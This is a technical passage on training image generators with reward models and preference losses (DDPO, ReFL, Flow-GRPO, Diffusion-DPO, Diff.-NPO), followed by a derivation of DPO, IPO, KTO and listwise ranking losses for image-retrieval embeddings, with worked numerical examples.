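The higher an image scores, the more the update raises the probability of every step that led to it, including steps that made no difference. The formula holds only for images from the current version of the model, so the model has to generate new ones after each update. A second version of DDPO reuses the same images for several updates. It multiplies each term by the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one and limits how far that ratio can move.

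The reward can be any number, whatever its source. Black and colleagues used the compressed size of the image file, which requires no judge, and the LAION aesthetic predictor, which learned from 176,000 human ratings. They also used AI feedback to reward images that match the prompt. LLaVA, a generative vision-language model, described each image, and the reward measured how close the description was to the prompt. DDPO worked better than the earlier approach, which retrains a generator on its own images with more weight on the high-scoring ones and relies on a rough approximation to the missing probability.

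### Passing the reward's gradient back to the generator

DDPO works by trial and error. Reward feedback learning (ReFL), which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, uses the fact that a reward model such as ImageReward is a neural network, so one can calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score. ReFL uses this information to adjust the generator.

ReFL relies on an observation about when the quality of an image becomes visible. Xu and colleagues stopped a 40-step generation at various points, had the model jump straight to a finished image, and scored the result. Up to step 15 every image scored badly. After step 30 the scores mostly separated the good images from the bad. ReFL therefore stops at a random point in the last ten steps, jumps to a predicted image $\hat y_\theta$, and passes the gradient back through that one step. Training alternates between two losses:

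$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\phi\big(r(x,\hat y_\theta)\big)\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,x,t)\rVert^2\big]$$

In the reward loss, $\phi$ turns a high reward into a low loss, and $\lambda=0.001$ keeps the influence of this loss small. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}$ comes from the generator's original training task, in which the network outputs $\epsilon_\theta$, a prediction of the known noise $\epsilon$ that was added to a real image. Continuing to train on this task slows overfitting to the reward.

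Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, took the same idea further with a method called DRaFT. It scores the actual final image and can pass the gradient back through the whole sampling process:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,z_T}\big[r\big(x,\text{sample}_\theta(x,z_T)\big)\big]$$

Here $\text{sample}_\theta$ stands for all 50 denoising steps. To fit this into memory, the researchers stored only the image at each step, recomputed everything else, and trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) instead of the full network.

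Backpropagating through all 50 steps was unnecessary. The gradient could grow out of control, and using only the last step gave the best reward for the computing time. But Xu and colleagues had found that training on the last step alone was very unstable. The two set-ups differ in several respects, including the use of LoRA, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results. Another variant, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished image twice and sums the gradients. This made training about twice as efficient, with roughly 10% more computation.

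Using the gradient makes training much faster. With the aesthetic predictor as the reward, DRaFT raised scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO, and DRaFT-LV learned about twice as fast as ReFL. The test used only 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal, and with enough training all the methods produced near-identical images. LoRA also allows the strength of the effect to be adjusted after training, because scaling the add-on matrices up or down moves the generator between its original and trained behaviour.

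The drawback is that the reward must have a gradient. A program that counts the giraffes in a picture doesn't provide one because it returns a whole number, but DDPO can still use that program as a reward.

### Picking the best of 64

The simplest way to use a reward model involves no training. The generator makes $n$ images for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets only the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-$n$ selection, beat training by a wide margin in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

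The experiment used each of three reward models in two ways. One method picked the best of 64 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The other fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ReFL and then generated a single image. Annotators ranked the results for each prompt. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won against the original model on real users' prompts.

| Reward model | Best of 64 | ReFL |
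|---|---|---|
| HPS | 67.24 | 52.86 |
| PickScore | 72.16 | 56.91 |
| ImageReward | 73.33 | 58.38 |

Selection leads by 14 to 15 points with every reward model, and by slightly more on a second set of deliberately difficult prompts. Since the same model supplies the reward in both columns, the gap reflects how each method uses it. ReFL achieved only part of the improvement that the reward model made possible through selection. It raised the average ImageReward score from 0.11 to 0.61, while selection raised it to 1.34.

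Best-of-64 is reranking, in which the reward model reorders existing candidates, like the second stage of a search engine. It requires a generator to produce 64 images per request instead of one, whereas fine-tuning adds no compute per request once training is done, so the comparison between them does not hold compute equal. A search engine already has its candidates and only has to score them. On this evidence, anyone with a good image reward model and a search engine should try reranking before training anything. The gain will be smaller when the collection holds few good matches, because a search engine can't generate 64 new attempts at the same picture.

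Fine-tuning a generator on its highest-reward images does not necessarily improve it. Xu and colleagues also tested RAFT, which generates ten images for each of 10,000 prompts, fine-tunes the generator on those with the highest reward, and repeats. People preferred its images to the original model's 49.9% of the time after one round, 30.9% after two, and 21.0% after three. The researchers attributed the decline to overfitting. In the same evaluation, ReFL won 58.8% of its comparisons.

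### Diffusion-DPO

The DPO loss contains the log-probability of each output. Wallace and colleagues replaced this term with a substitute in their method, Diffusion-DPO. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds its own method on Diffusion-DPO.

The substitute is the denoising error. Take a finished image $y$, add known noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t$, and measure how badly a model predicts that noise:

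$$e_\theta(y,t)=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,x,t)\rVert^2$$

A small error goes with a high probability. More precisely, reducing the error raises a lower bound on the image's log-probability, which is how diffusion models learn in the first place. Diffusion-DPO therefore takes the DPO loss and replaces the change in log-probability since preference training began with the improvement in denoising over the reference model:

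$$\delta_\theta(y,t)=e_{\text{ref}}(y,t)-e_\theta(y,t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diff-DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D},\,t}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,T\,\omega(\lambda_t)\big[\delta_\theta(y_w,t)-\delta_\theta(y_l,t)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The difference in the square brackets is positive when the policy has improved more on the preferred image $y_w$ than on the rejected image $y_l$. As in ordinary DPO, $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to this difference. The factor $T$, the number of denoising steps, appears because training samples one random step $t$ instead of using all of them. The function $\omega(\lambda_t)$ gives some noise levels more weight than others.

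Suppose the three factors multiply to 1,000, and the policy's error is 0.002 lower than the reference model's on the preferred image and 0.001 higher on the rejected one. The bracket is then 0.003, the sigmoid of 3 is about 0.95, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05. A third of the 0.003 comes from the policy getting worse at the rejected image. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error, it can fall even if the policy doesn't improve on the preferred image.

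Each update needs only two stored images and a few passes through the network, without generating new images. The method can learn directly from human choices like those in Pick-a-Pic. It has the same weakness as DPO, because a fixed set of pairs doesn't include the mistakes the generator makes once training has begun to change it.

### Learning from groups of new images

Online methods generate and score new images throughout training. DDPO already did this, but *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as unstable on large sets of prompts. Two groups solved the problem in May 2025 by using GRPO, which compares several outputs for the same input.

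Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes an image $y$ with noise $\epsilon$ as $z_t=(1-t)\,y+t\,\epsilon$, where $t$ now runs from 0 (the image) to 1 (pure noise), and the network learns the velocity $v=\epsilon-y$, the direction from image to noise. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and follows the velocity backwards. Only the starting noise is random, and each step after it has one possible outcome, so reward training has no alternative steps to make more or less likely.

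Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, put the randomness back. Their sampler adds fresh noise $\epsilon$ at every step and corrects the direction of travel to compensate:

$$z_{t+\Delta t}=z_t+\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(z_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon$$

Time runs backwards, so $\Delta t$ is negative. With very small steps, the correction in the inner brackets keeps the distribution of images at each noise level the same as before. Each step is again a draw from a bell curve, so its probability is easy to compute. Too little noise $\sigma_t$ slows the model's exploration, and far too much degrades the images so badly that they earn no reward.

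For each prompt, the model then generates a group of $G$ images, which get advantages $A_i$ as in ordinary GRPO. One of the rewards in Flow-GRPO is for counting. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the images show four, three, four and two, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 1 and 0.5. The average is 0.81, so both correct images are above it and the others below. According to *CANDOR* (2026), the Flow-GRPO code divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the whole batch, not of the group. This affects the size of the update but not which images get a positive advantage.

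The objective resembles DDPO's second version, with the advantage in place of the raw reward:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\kappa,1+\kappa)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the probability of a step under the current model with its probability when the model generated the image. The clip function removes the incentive to move that ratio beyond a small margin $\kappa$. For Gaussian steps, the KL penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the velocities that the policy and the reference model predict. Training uses rough images made in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, and this change made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

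On GenEval, a benchmark that uses object detectors to check counts, colours and positions, Flow-GRPO raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95%. Accuracy at writing requested text on a sign rose from 59% to 92%. Programs checked the images in both cases, so neither result relied on human preferences. The improvement in counting partly carried over to larger numbers. After training on two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. A third experiment used PickScore, which is based on human choices, and raised the average score from 21.72 to 23.31.

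DanceGRPO, from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, adds randomness in a similar way and works on both diffusion and flow models. It starts all images for a prompt from the same noise, so they differ only through the randomness added later. The researchers found that separate starting noise made video training unstable. They left out the KL penalty because it made little difference in their tests, whereas Liu and colleagues needed it to preserve image quality and variety.

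Xue and colleagues compared four methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, training once for HPS v2.1 (an update of HPS v2) and once for the CLIP score. They used an online version of DPO.

| Method | HPS v2.1 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| DPO | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

DPO barely moved the scores, and ReFL came close to DanceGRPO. These scores measure how much each method raised the reward it trained on, not how much people like the images. On FLUX, training on HPS v2.1 alone lowered the GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561 and gave the pictures an "oily" look. Adding the CLIP score as a second reward brought GenEval up to 0.687. Because the two rewards are on different scales, DanceGRPO adds their advantages instead of the rewards themselves. In a test with 240 prompts, human artists preferred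 FLUX's images after training to those from before.

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) gets rid of step probabilities altogether. It generates images with any sampler, scores them, and then goes back to the ordinary training task of adding noise to a finished image and predicting the velocity. The reward $r$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, determines whether the model should move towards an image or away from it. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) gives the two velocities that make this possible, where $v_{\text{old}}$ belongs to the model that generated the images:

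$$v^+=(1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}+\beta\,v_\theta,\qquad v^-=(1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}-\beta\,v_\theta$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NFT}}=\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\lVert v^+-v\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert v^--v\rVert^2\big]$$

$v^-$ reverses the policy's change to the old velocity. For an image with a reward of 1, only the $v^+$ term is left, and the policy learns to produce more images like it. For an image with a reward of 0, training fits $v^-$ to the image, which pushes the policy away from it. The random starting noise provides enough variety that the sampler doesn't need to add more noise. *DiffusionNFT* reports reaching good rewards up to 25 times more efficiently than Flow-GRPO.

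### What post-training looks like in 2026

In May 2025, Xue and colleagues wrote that image models in commercial use relied mostly on DPO and ReFL. Work on GRPO has grown quickly since then, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists applications to video, speech and 3D objects as well as images.

Preference training usually comes last. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes two stages, citing Qwen-Image and Z-Image as examples of the first. Models are first fine-tuned on carefully chosen images, then trained with preference optimisation to learn what imitation can't teach. DPO is still used in the second stage. *Lens* (2026), a technical report on a new text-to-image model, calls DPO-style methods relatively simple and stable, though Lens itself uses reinforcement learning. Its reward is based on a rubric, a written list of criteria, because a badly designed reward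 can make images worse or less varied.

Newer algorithms mainly speed up training. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects results in which TempFlow-GRPO, a variant of Flow-GRPO, reaches 97% on GenEval in 3,800 training steps, compared with 95% in 5,600 for the original. Another method, AWM, matches Flow-GRPO's results 8 to 24 times faster. GenEval scores are now too close to 100% to distinguish the best methods.

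When images are compared only with others for the same prompt, the least poor one counts as good even if all of them are poor. *AdaGRPO* (2026) criticises this and the random choice of training prompts, and adapts both the comparison and the choice of prompts to what the model can currently do.

Another weakness of GRPO is that it gives every step in generating an image the same credit. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) brought back the critic, a second network that GRPO was designed to avoid. The critic predicts the final reward from a half-finished image, which makes it possible to identify the steps that helped. They trained each method for 300 rounds with the same number of images per round. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method with a critic reached a GenEval score of 0.976, against 0.962 for GRPO, while DDPO failed to train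 at all. The advantage was larger when the model had to satisfy three rewards at once (0.924 against 0.771). But GRPO scored higher in that test on HPS v2.1, the reward based on human preferences (0.339 against 0.313), so part of the critic's gain came from trading away some of that reward.

### Preferences that don't fit on one scale

All the methods so far assume that a single number can express how good an image is. Suppose three people rank pictures A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, so the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent them.

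Hu and colleagues drop the scores and work with the probability $P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$ that one image beats another. Their method, Diff.-NPO, adapts an idea from language models and treats training as a game between two policies, $p_1$ and $p_2$, that each try to produce the preferred image:

$$J(p_1,p_2)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim p_1,\,y_2\sim p_2}\big[P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\big]-\tau D_{\text{KL}}(p_1\|p_{\text{ref}})+\tau D_{\text{KL}}(p_2\|p_{\text{ref}})$$

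Training adjusts the policy $p_1$ to maximize $J$ and $p_2$ to minimize it, and penalizes each for straying from the reference model. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its policy. In the example above, that could mean producing A, B and C equally often, since always producing the same one would lose to one of the others.

In practice the model plays against its own previous version. Let $\Delta_m=e_m(y_l,t)-e_m(y_w,t)$ be how much better a model $m$ denoises the preferred image than the rejected one. The loss is then

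$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,T\,\omega(\lambda_t)\big[\Delta_\theta-\gamma\,\Delta_{\text{ref}}-(1-\gamma)\,\Delta_{\text{prev}}\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ gives Diffusion-DPO on newly generated pairs. With $\gamma=0$, the model is trained only to improve on its previous version, without being kept close to the reference model. Overall, $\gamma=0.5$ worked best.

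Diff.-NPO beat the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 78.5% of comparisons on Pick-a-Pic prompts, averaged over five metrics, while online Diffusion-DPO beat it in 74.8%. On the larger SDXL model, the figures were 77.7% and 74.2%. Both training and evaluation used scoring models instead of human judges. For each prompt, the model generated eight images, and five scoring models (PickScore, HPS v2, CLIP, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward) ranked them. The images with the best and worst average rank became the training pair. The same five models served as the test metrics, which favours any method that is good at raising their scores.

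Another problem with the Nash interpretation is that average ranks put the eight images in a single order, so the method has no circular preferences to learn within a group. The gain over Diffusion-DPO probably comes from comparing the model with its previous version as well as the reference model. The experiments don't test whether giving up the single scale helps with real human disagreement.

### Steering the generator without retraining it

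Best-of-$n$ is one of several methods that act only while the model is generating. Others, called guidance methods, calculate at each step which change to the noisy image would raise the reward and push the image slightly in that direction. Clark and colleagues point out that most reward models learned from clean images and are unreliable on noisy ones. Scoring a predicted clean image instead only partly helps, because early predictions are blurry.

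The critic that Liang and colleagues trained doesn't have this problem, because it learned from noisy images in the first place. After training they reuse it for guidance. With $V$ for the reward it predicts, they adjust the generator's noise prediction to

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,x,t)-\eta\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{z_t}V(z_t,x,t)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength and the square root matches the push to the current noise level. They report that this improves the images further, on top of the gains from training.

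One can also leave the steps alone and search for better starting noise. DOODL passes the reward's gradient back through the whole sampling process, as DRaFT does, but uses it to adjust the starting noise $z_T$ instead of the network. It needs no training, but it repeats the search for every prompt and is much slower to use. Changes made during generation can also reduce the variety of the images, according to *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), so avoiding training doesn't avoid that problem.

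## How can a retrieval model be trained with a preference loss?

For a retrieval model, the probability of each possible result follows directly from the similarities it already computes. This makes the DPO loss simpler for image search than for language models.

### Retrieval as a one-step decision

Afzali and colleagues describe retrieval as a single-step decision. The state is the query $x$, the action is the item $y$ that the model returns, and the reward $r(x,y)$ is how good that item is for that query. The task ends after one action, so unlike in a diffusion model, there are no earlier steps that share credit for the reward.

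The policy is a softmax over similarities. Let $s_\theta(x,y)$ be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the query and the item, $\tau$ the temperature and $\mathcal{Y}$ the list of items:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_\theta(x,y)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}}e^{s_\theta(x,y')/\tau}}$$

This is the fraction from CLIP's contrastive loss, with the whole database in place of the batch. Afzali and colleagues mostly use it with an image as the query and a list of captions as the items. For image search, the text is the query and the images are the items, but the formula is the same.

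A search engine sorts the items by similarity and shows the top ones, rather than drawing them at random from this distribution. A higher similarity always means a higher probability, so sorting by either gives the same order, and the choice of policy affects only the training.

### The DPO loss for embeddings

The DPO loss is built from $d_\theta(y)$, the change in an item's log-probability since preference training began. For the softmax policy, the log-probability is

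$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{s_\theta(x,y)}{\tau}-\log\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}}e^{s_\theta(x,y')/\tau}$$

The normalizing sum runs over every item in the database and changes after each training step, so recomputing it for 75 million images would be too slow. But for a given query, this sum is the same for the preferred item $y_w$ and the rejected item $y_l$, so it cancels when the DPO loss subtracts one log-probability from the other. The reference model's sum cancels in the same way.

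Write $g_\theta=s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)$ for the similarity gap between the two items, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ for the same gap under the reference model. Then

$$h_\theta=d_\theta(y_w)-d_\theta(y_l)=\frac{g_\theta-g_{\text{ref}}}{\tau},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta)\big]$$

The loss depends only on how much larger the similarity gap between the preferred and rejected items is under the trained model than under the reference model. Each training step needs four similarities per pair, two of which come from the frozen reference model and can be computed in advance. It doesn't require sampling from the policy or using any other items. The formula is exact, whereas Diffusion-DPO has to replace the log-probability with a denoising error.

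Suppose the reference model gives the preferred picture a similarity of 0.25 and the rejected one 0.27, which ranks them in the wrong order. After some training, the similarities are 0.27 and 0.26, so the gap has grown by 0.03, from −0.02 to 0.01. Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 gives $h_\theta = 3$. With $\beta=0.1$, the input to the sigmoid is 0.3, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.554.

If the temperature is fixed, only the ratio $\beta/\tau$ matters, so a value of $\beta$ can't be interpreted without knowing $\tau$. In the example, the ratio is 10. Afzali and colleagues use $\beta=1$ for DPO, which would make the ratio 100 at the same temperature. The same small change in similarities would then reduce the loss to 0.05, leaving the model little to learn from the pair.

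### When one encoder stays frozen

Afzali and colleagues freeze the text network and train only the image network. The caption embeddings $T(y_w)$ and $T(y_l)$ then stay where they are, and the formula for $h_\theta$ simplifies. With $I_\theta(x)$ for the embedding of the query image,

$$h_\theta=\frac{1}{\tau}\big(I_\theta(x)-I_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\cdot\big(T(y_w)-T(y_l)\big)$$

The left-hand bracket is how far the image embedding has moved since training began. The right-hand bracket is an arrow from the rejected caption to the preferred one. Their product measures how far the image has moved in that direction, and movement at right angles to it leaves the loss unchanged. With the constants written out, each training step follows

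$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\frac{\beta}{\tau}\,\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)\left[\frac{\partial I_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta}\right]^{\!\top}\big(T(y_w)-T(y_l)\big)$$

The matrix of derivatives converts the desired movement into changes to the network's parameters. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)$ scales the step. It starts at 0.5 for every pair and shrinks as the gap grows. In the worked example, it falls to 0.43, or to 0.05 with $\beta=1$.

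This weight only weakly keeps the model close to the reference, although Afzali and colleagues describe it as a mechanism for doing so. The weight never becomes negative, so the loss never pulls the embedding back, however far it has moved in the preferred direction. If training on other pairs moves the embedding in the wrong direction for this pair, the weight rises towards 1.

For image search, one can freeze the image network instead and train the text network. The formula is the same with the roles of text and image swapped, so the query's text embedding moves along the line between two image embeddings. The stored image embeddings all stay valid, so there is no need to process 75 million pictures again. Training finds a better position for each query, much like rewording "sofa" as "bright, tidy sofa". However, the image embeddings can't move. If the frozen network gives a well-lit photo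 and a dim photo of the same sofa almost the same embedding, moving the query can hardly separate their scores.

### IPO and KTO

When every judgement of a pair goes the same way, the DPO loss has no lowest point. It keeps falling as the gap grows, which is one way DPO can overfit. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the sigmoid with a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h_\theta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

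With $\beta=0.1$, the target for $h_\theta$ is 5, so at a temperature of 0.01 the gap should grow by 0.05. In the worked example, $h_\theta$ rises from 0 to 3 and the loss drops from 25 to 4. If $h_\theta$ exceeds 5, the gradient changes sign and pushes the gap back down, which cannot happen with the DPO loss.

In practice, the target can be too far away to matter. Afzali and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 for IPO, which puts the target at 50. At a temperature of 0.01, the gap would have to grow by 0.5 to reach it, far more than the differences of a few hundredths that usually decide a ranking. After the change in the example, the push would still have 94% of its original strength.

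Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, doesn't need pairs. Each training example is a single item with a label, desired or undesired. Let $r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,d_\theta(y)$, and let $z$ be $\beta$ times the average KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[w(y)\,(1-v(x,y))\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y)-z\big)&\text{if }y\text{ is desired}\\ \sigma\big(z-r_\theta(x,y)\big)&\text{if }y\text{ is undesired}\end{cases}$$

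The weight $w(y)$ takes one value for desired items and another for undesired ones, which helps when the data contain many more of one kind. The divergence $z$ is a baseline, and training is meant to raise desired items above it and push undesired items below it.

This format suits search logs, where a person may approve or reject one result without comparing it with another. With a single item, there is nothing to subtract, so the sum over the database no longer cancels. Afzali and colleagues could compute this sum easily because their training set has only 100 classes and therefore few captions. A search engine with millions of images would have to estimate it from a sample.

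The sum also has the benefit that a KTO update affects the similarities of all the items in it, while a DPO update affects only two. The KTO update affects them all because raising the probability of one item in a softmax lowers the total probability of the rest.

### Dividing by raw cosines instead

Zhang and colleagues, who trained their model on rankings from other models, chose a different policy. They divide each cosine similarity by the sum of all of them, without exponentials or a temperature:

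$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{s_\theta(x,y)}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}}s_\theta(x,y')}$$

The sum cancels here too, but what remains is a ratio of similarities instead of a difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{s_\theta(x,y_w)}{s_{\text{ref}}(x,y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{s_\theta(x,y_l)}{s_{\text{ref}}(x,y_l)}\right)\right]$$

Unlike a softmax, which accepts any number, the formula works only for positive cosines. A negative cosine would give a negative probability, which has no logarithm. The pictures at the top of a search usually have positive cosines, but the model doesn't guarantee this.

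The two policies also behave very differently in training. The following figures are calculated from the formula and are not results from the paper. In the worked example, the preferred picture's similarity is multiplied by 1.08 and the rejected one's by 0.96. The logarithms of these factors differ by 0.115. Zhang and colleagues use $\beta=0.05$, so the input to the sigmoid is 0.006, and the loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.690. The weight on the pair falls from 0.500 to 0.499.

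The reference model affects the gradient only through this weight, so it hardly slows training if the weight hardly changes. The ratio between the two similarities would have to grow by a factor of $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, for the weight to halve. With the softmax policy at $\beta/\tau=10$, the weight halves once the gap between the similarities has grown by 0.11.

*Lean Finder* (Lu, Emond and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem even though its loss uses differences. Lean Finder is a text search engine for theorems written in the proof language Lean. Its 1,154 preference examples come from users' votes and GPT-4o's judgements. The loss multiplies the growth in the raw cosine gap by $\beta=0.1$, with no temperature. A gap between two cosines lies between −2 and 2, so it can grow by at most 4, which would lower the weight only from 0.5 to 0.4.

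The reference model therefore has very little effect at the settings both groups chose. The ordinary contrastive loss, which both add to the preference loss, is more likely what keeps their models from changing too much. Zhang and colleagues also tried a loss without a reference model, and attributed the resulting collapse in search ability to the lack of regularisation. But the reference model barely regularised their DPO loss either, and both versions included the contrastive loss, so the collapse probably had another cause.

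### Removing the reference model

Zhao, Luan and colleagues (2025) remove the reference model in *Guiding Cross-Modal Representations with MLLM Priors via Preference Alignment*. Their method, MAPLE, trains a generative vision-language model to produce embeddings for search. Storing a second copy of this model would take a lot of memory, so they assume the reference gives every item the same probability. This makes its gap $g_{\text{ref}}$ zero, leaving only the current gap.

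The preferences in MAPLE are AI feedback. A frozen Qwen2-VL model receives an image and a text and answers whether they match. The score $\alpha$ is the probability it gives to "Yes" rather than "No". For query $i$, the candidates in order of this score are $y_{i,0},\dots,y_{i,K}$, with scores $\alpha_{i,k}$ and similarities $s_{i,k}$ to the query. The pairwise loss over $N$ queries is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k<l}(\alpha_{i,k}-\alpha_{i,l})\,\log\sigma\big(\beta(s_{i,k}-s_{i,l})\big)$$

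Zhao and colleagues average the loss over text-to-image and image-to-text retrieval. The factor in front of the logarithm gives more weight to pairs when the judge's scores differ more. $\beta$ starts at $1/0.07$, or about 14.3, and is learned during training.

In the worked example, the loss before this factor falls from 0.85 to 0.62. It starts above 0.693 because the pair is in the wrong order. With a reference model, as in DPO, every pair starts at 0.693, whatever its order. If the model already scores the preferred picture 0.35 and the rejected one 0.20, DPO still gives the pair a starting weight of 0.5, the same as a pair in the wrong order. MAPLE gives it a weight of about 0.1, so training concentrates on pairs that are in the wrong order.

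Conversely, a pair can have a low DPO loss, and so count as learned, while the rejected picture still ranks higher. If the preferred picture scores 0.10 lower than the rejected one under the reference model and training reduces the gap to 0.05, the loss with $\beta/\tau=100$ is below 0.01.

Without the reference model, the loss is an old one. Since $-\log\sigma(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, each pair contributes

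$$\log\big(1+e^{-\beta(s_w-s_l)}\big)$$

This is the pairwise logistic loss of RankNet, which Burges and colleagues published in 2005. It belongs to learning to rank, the branch of machine learning that trains models to order documents for a query. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes RankNet as the Bradley-Terry model applied to every pair in a ranking. Apart from the $\alpha$ factor, the pairwise version of MAPLE is RankNet with a scaled cosine similarity as the score.

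*LiPO* (Liu, Qin et al., 2024) proves that DPO on two answers is the same pairwise logistic loss as RankNet, with each answer's score measured relative to the reference model. In retrieval, this means that DPO compares the gap between the preferred and rejected images' scores with the reference model's gap for that pair, while RankNet compares it with zero.

### From pairs to ranked lists

Judges often rank several items at once, and splitting the ranking into pairs discards some of its structure. According to *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (2021), minimising a pairwise loss often fails to give the best ranking. Learning-to-rank researchers had already developed listwise losses to address this problem, beginning with ListNet in 2007 and ListMLE in 2008.

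These losses rest on the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best item, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If the items in order have scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$, the probability of that order is

$$P(y_1\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}}$$

If three pictures have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of choosing the highest-scoring picture first is 0.67, and the probability of then choosing the second-highest from the remaining two is 0.73. The probability of the whole order is their product, 0.49. With two items there is only one choice, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

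The listwise version of MAPLE uses the same series of choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}w_{i,k}\,\log\frac{e^{\beta s_{i,k}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\beta s_{i,j}}}$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is candidate $k$'s average lead in $\alpha$ over the candidates below it. Without these weights, the formula is ListMLE. The term for $k=0$ is one half of CLIP's contrastive loss, with similar pictures as the wrong answers. The contrastive loss covers only the choice of the best match, while the listwise loss also covers the order of the rest. Zhao and colleagues found that the listwise version worked better than the pairwise one in most of their tests.

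A listwise loss can keep the reference model. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the unknown term $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the DPO derivation cancels at every stage of the product. In retrieval, the sum over the database also adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels too. A retrieval model can therefore be trained even on a full ranking without scoring the rest of the collection.

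A ranking alone still doesn't show how strong the preferences are. Liu and colleagues give the example of one list with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and another with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. ListMLE treats the two lists identically, although the items in the second are almost equally good. MAPLE distinguishes them by weighting the pairs in its pairwise loss. The pair of top and bottom items would get a weight of 0.98 in the first list and 0.02 in the second.

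MAPLE doesn't take into account where in the results a mistake occurs, and for a search engine this matters a great deal. LambdaRank, a successor to RankNet, weights each pair by how much a standard ranking score would change if the two items swapped places. Liu and colleagues use this weight:

$$\Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\text{rank}_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\text{rank}_j)}\right|$$

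where $\psi$ is an item's quality label and the ranks come from the model's current order. For the same difference in quality, swapping results 1 and 2 counts about 5,000 times as much as swapping results 299 and 300. Liu and colleagues report that this loss outperformed DPO on language tasks, where a reward model supplied most of the labels. Image search has more to gain from it, since people look mainly at the top of the page.

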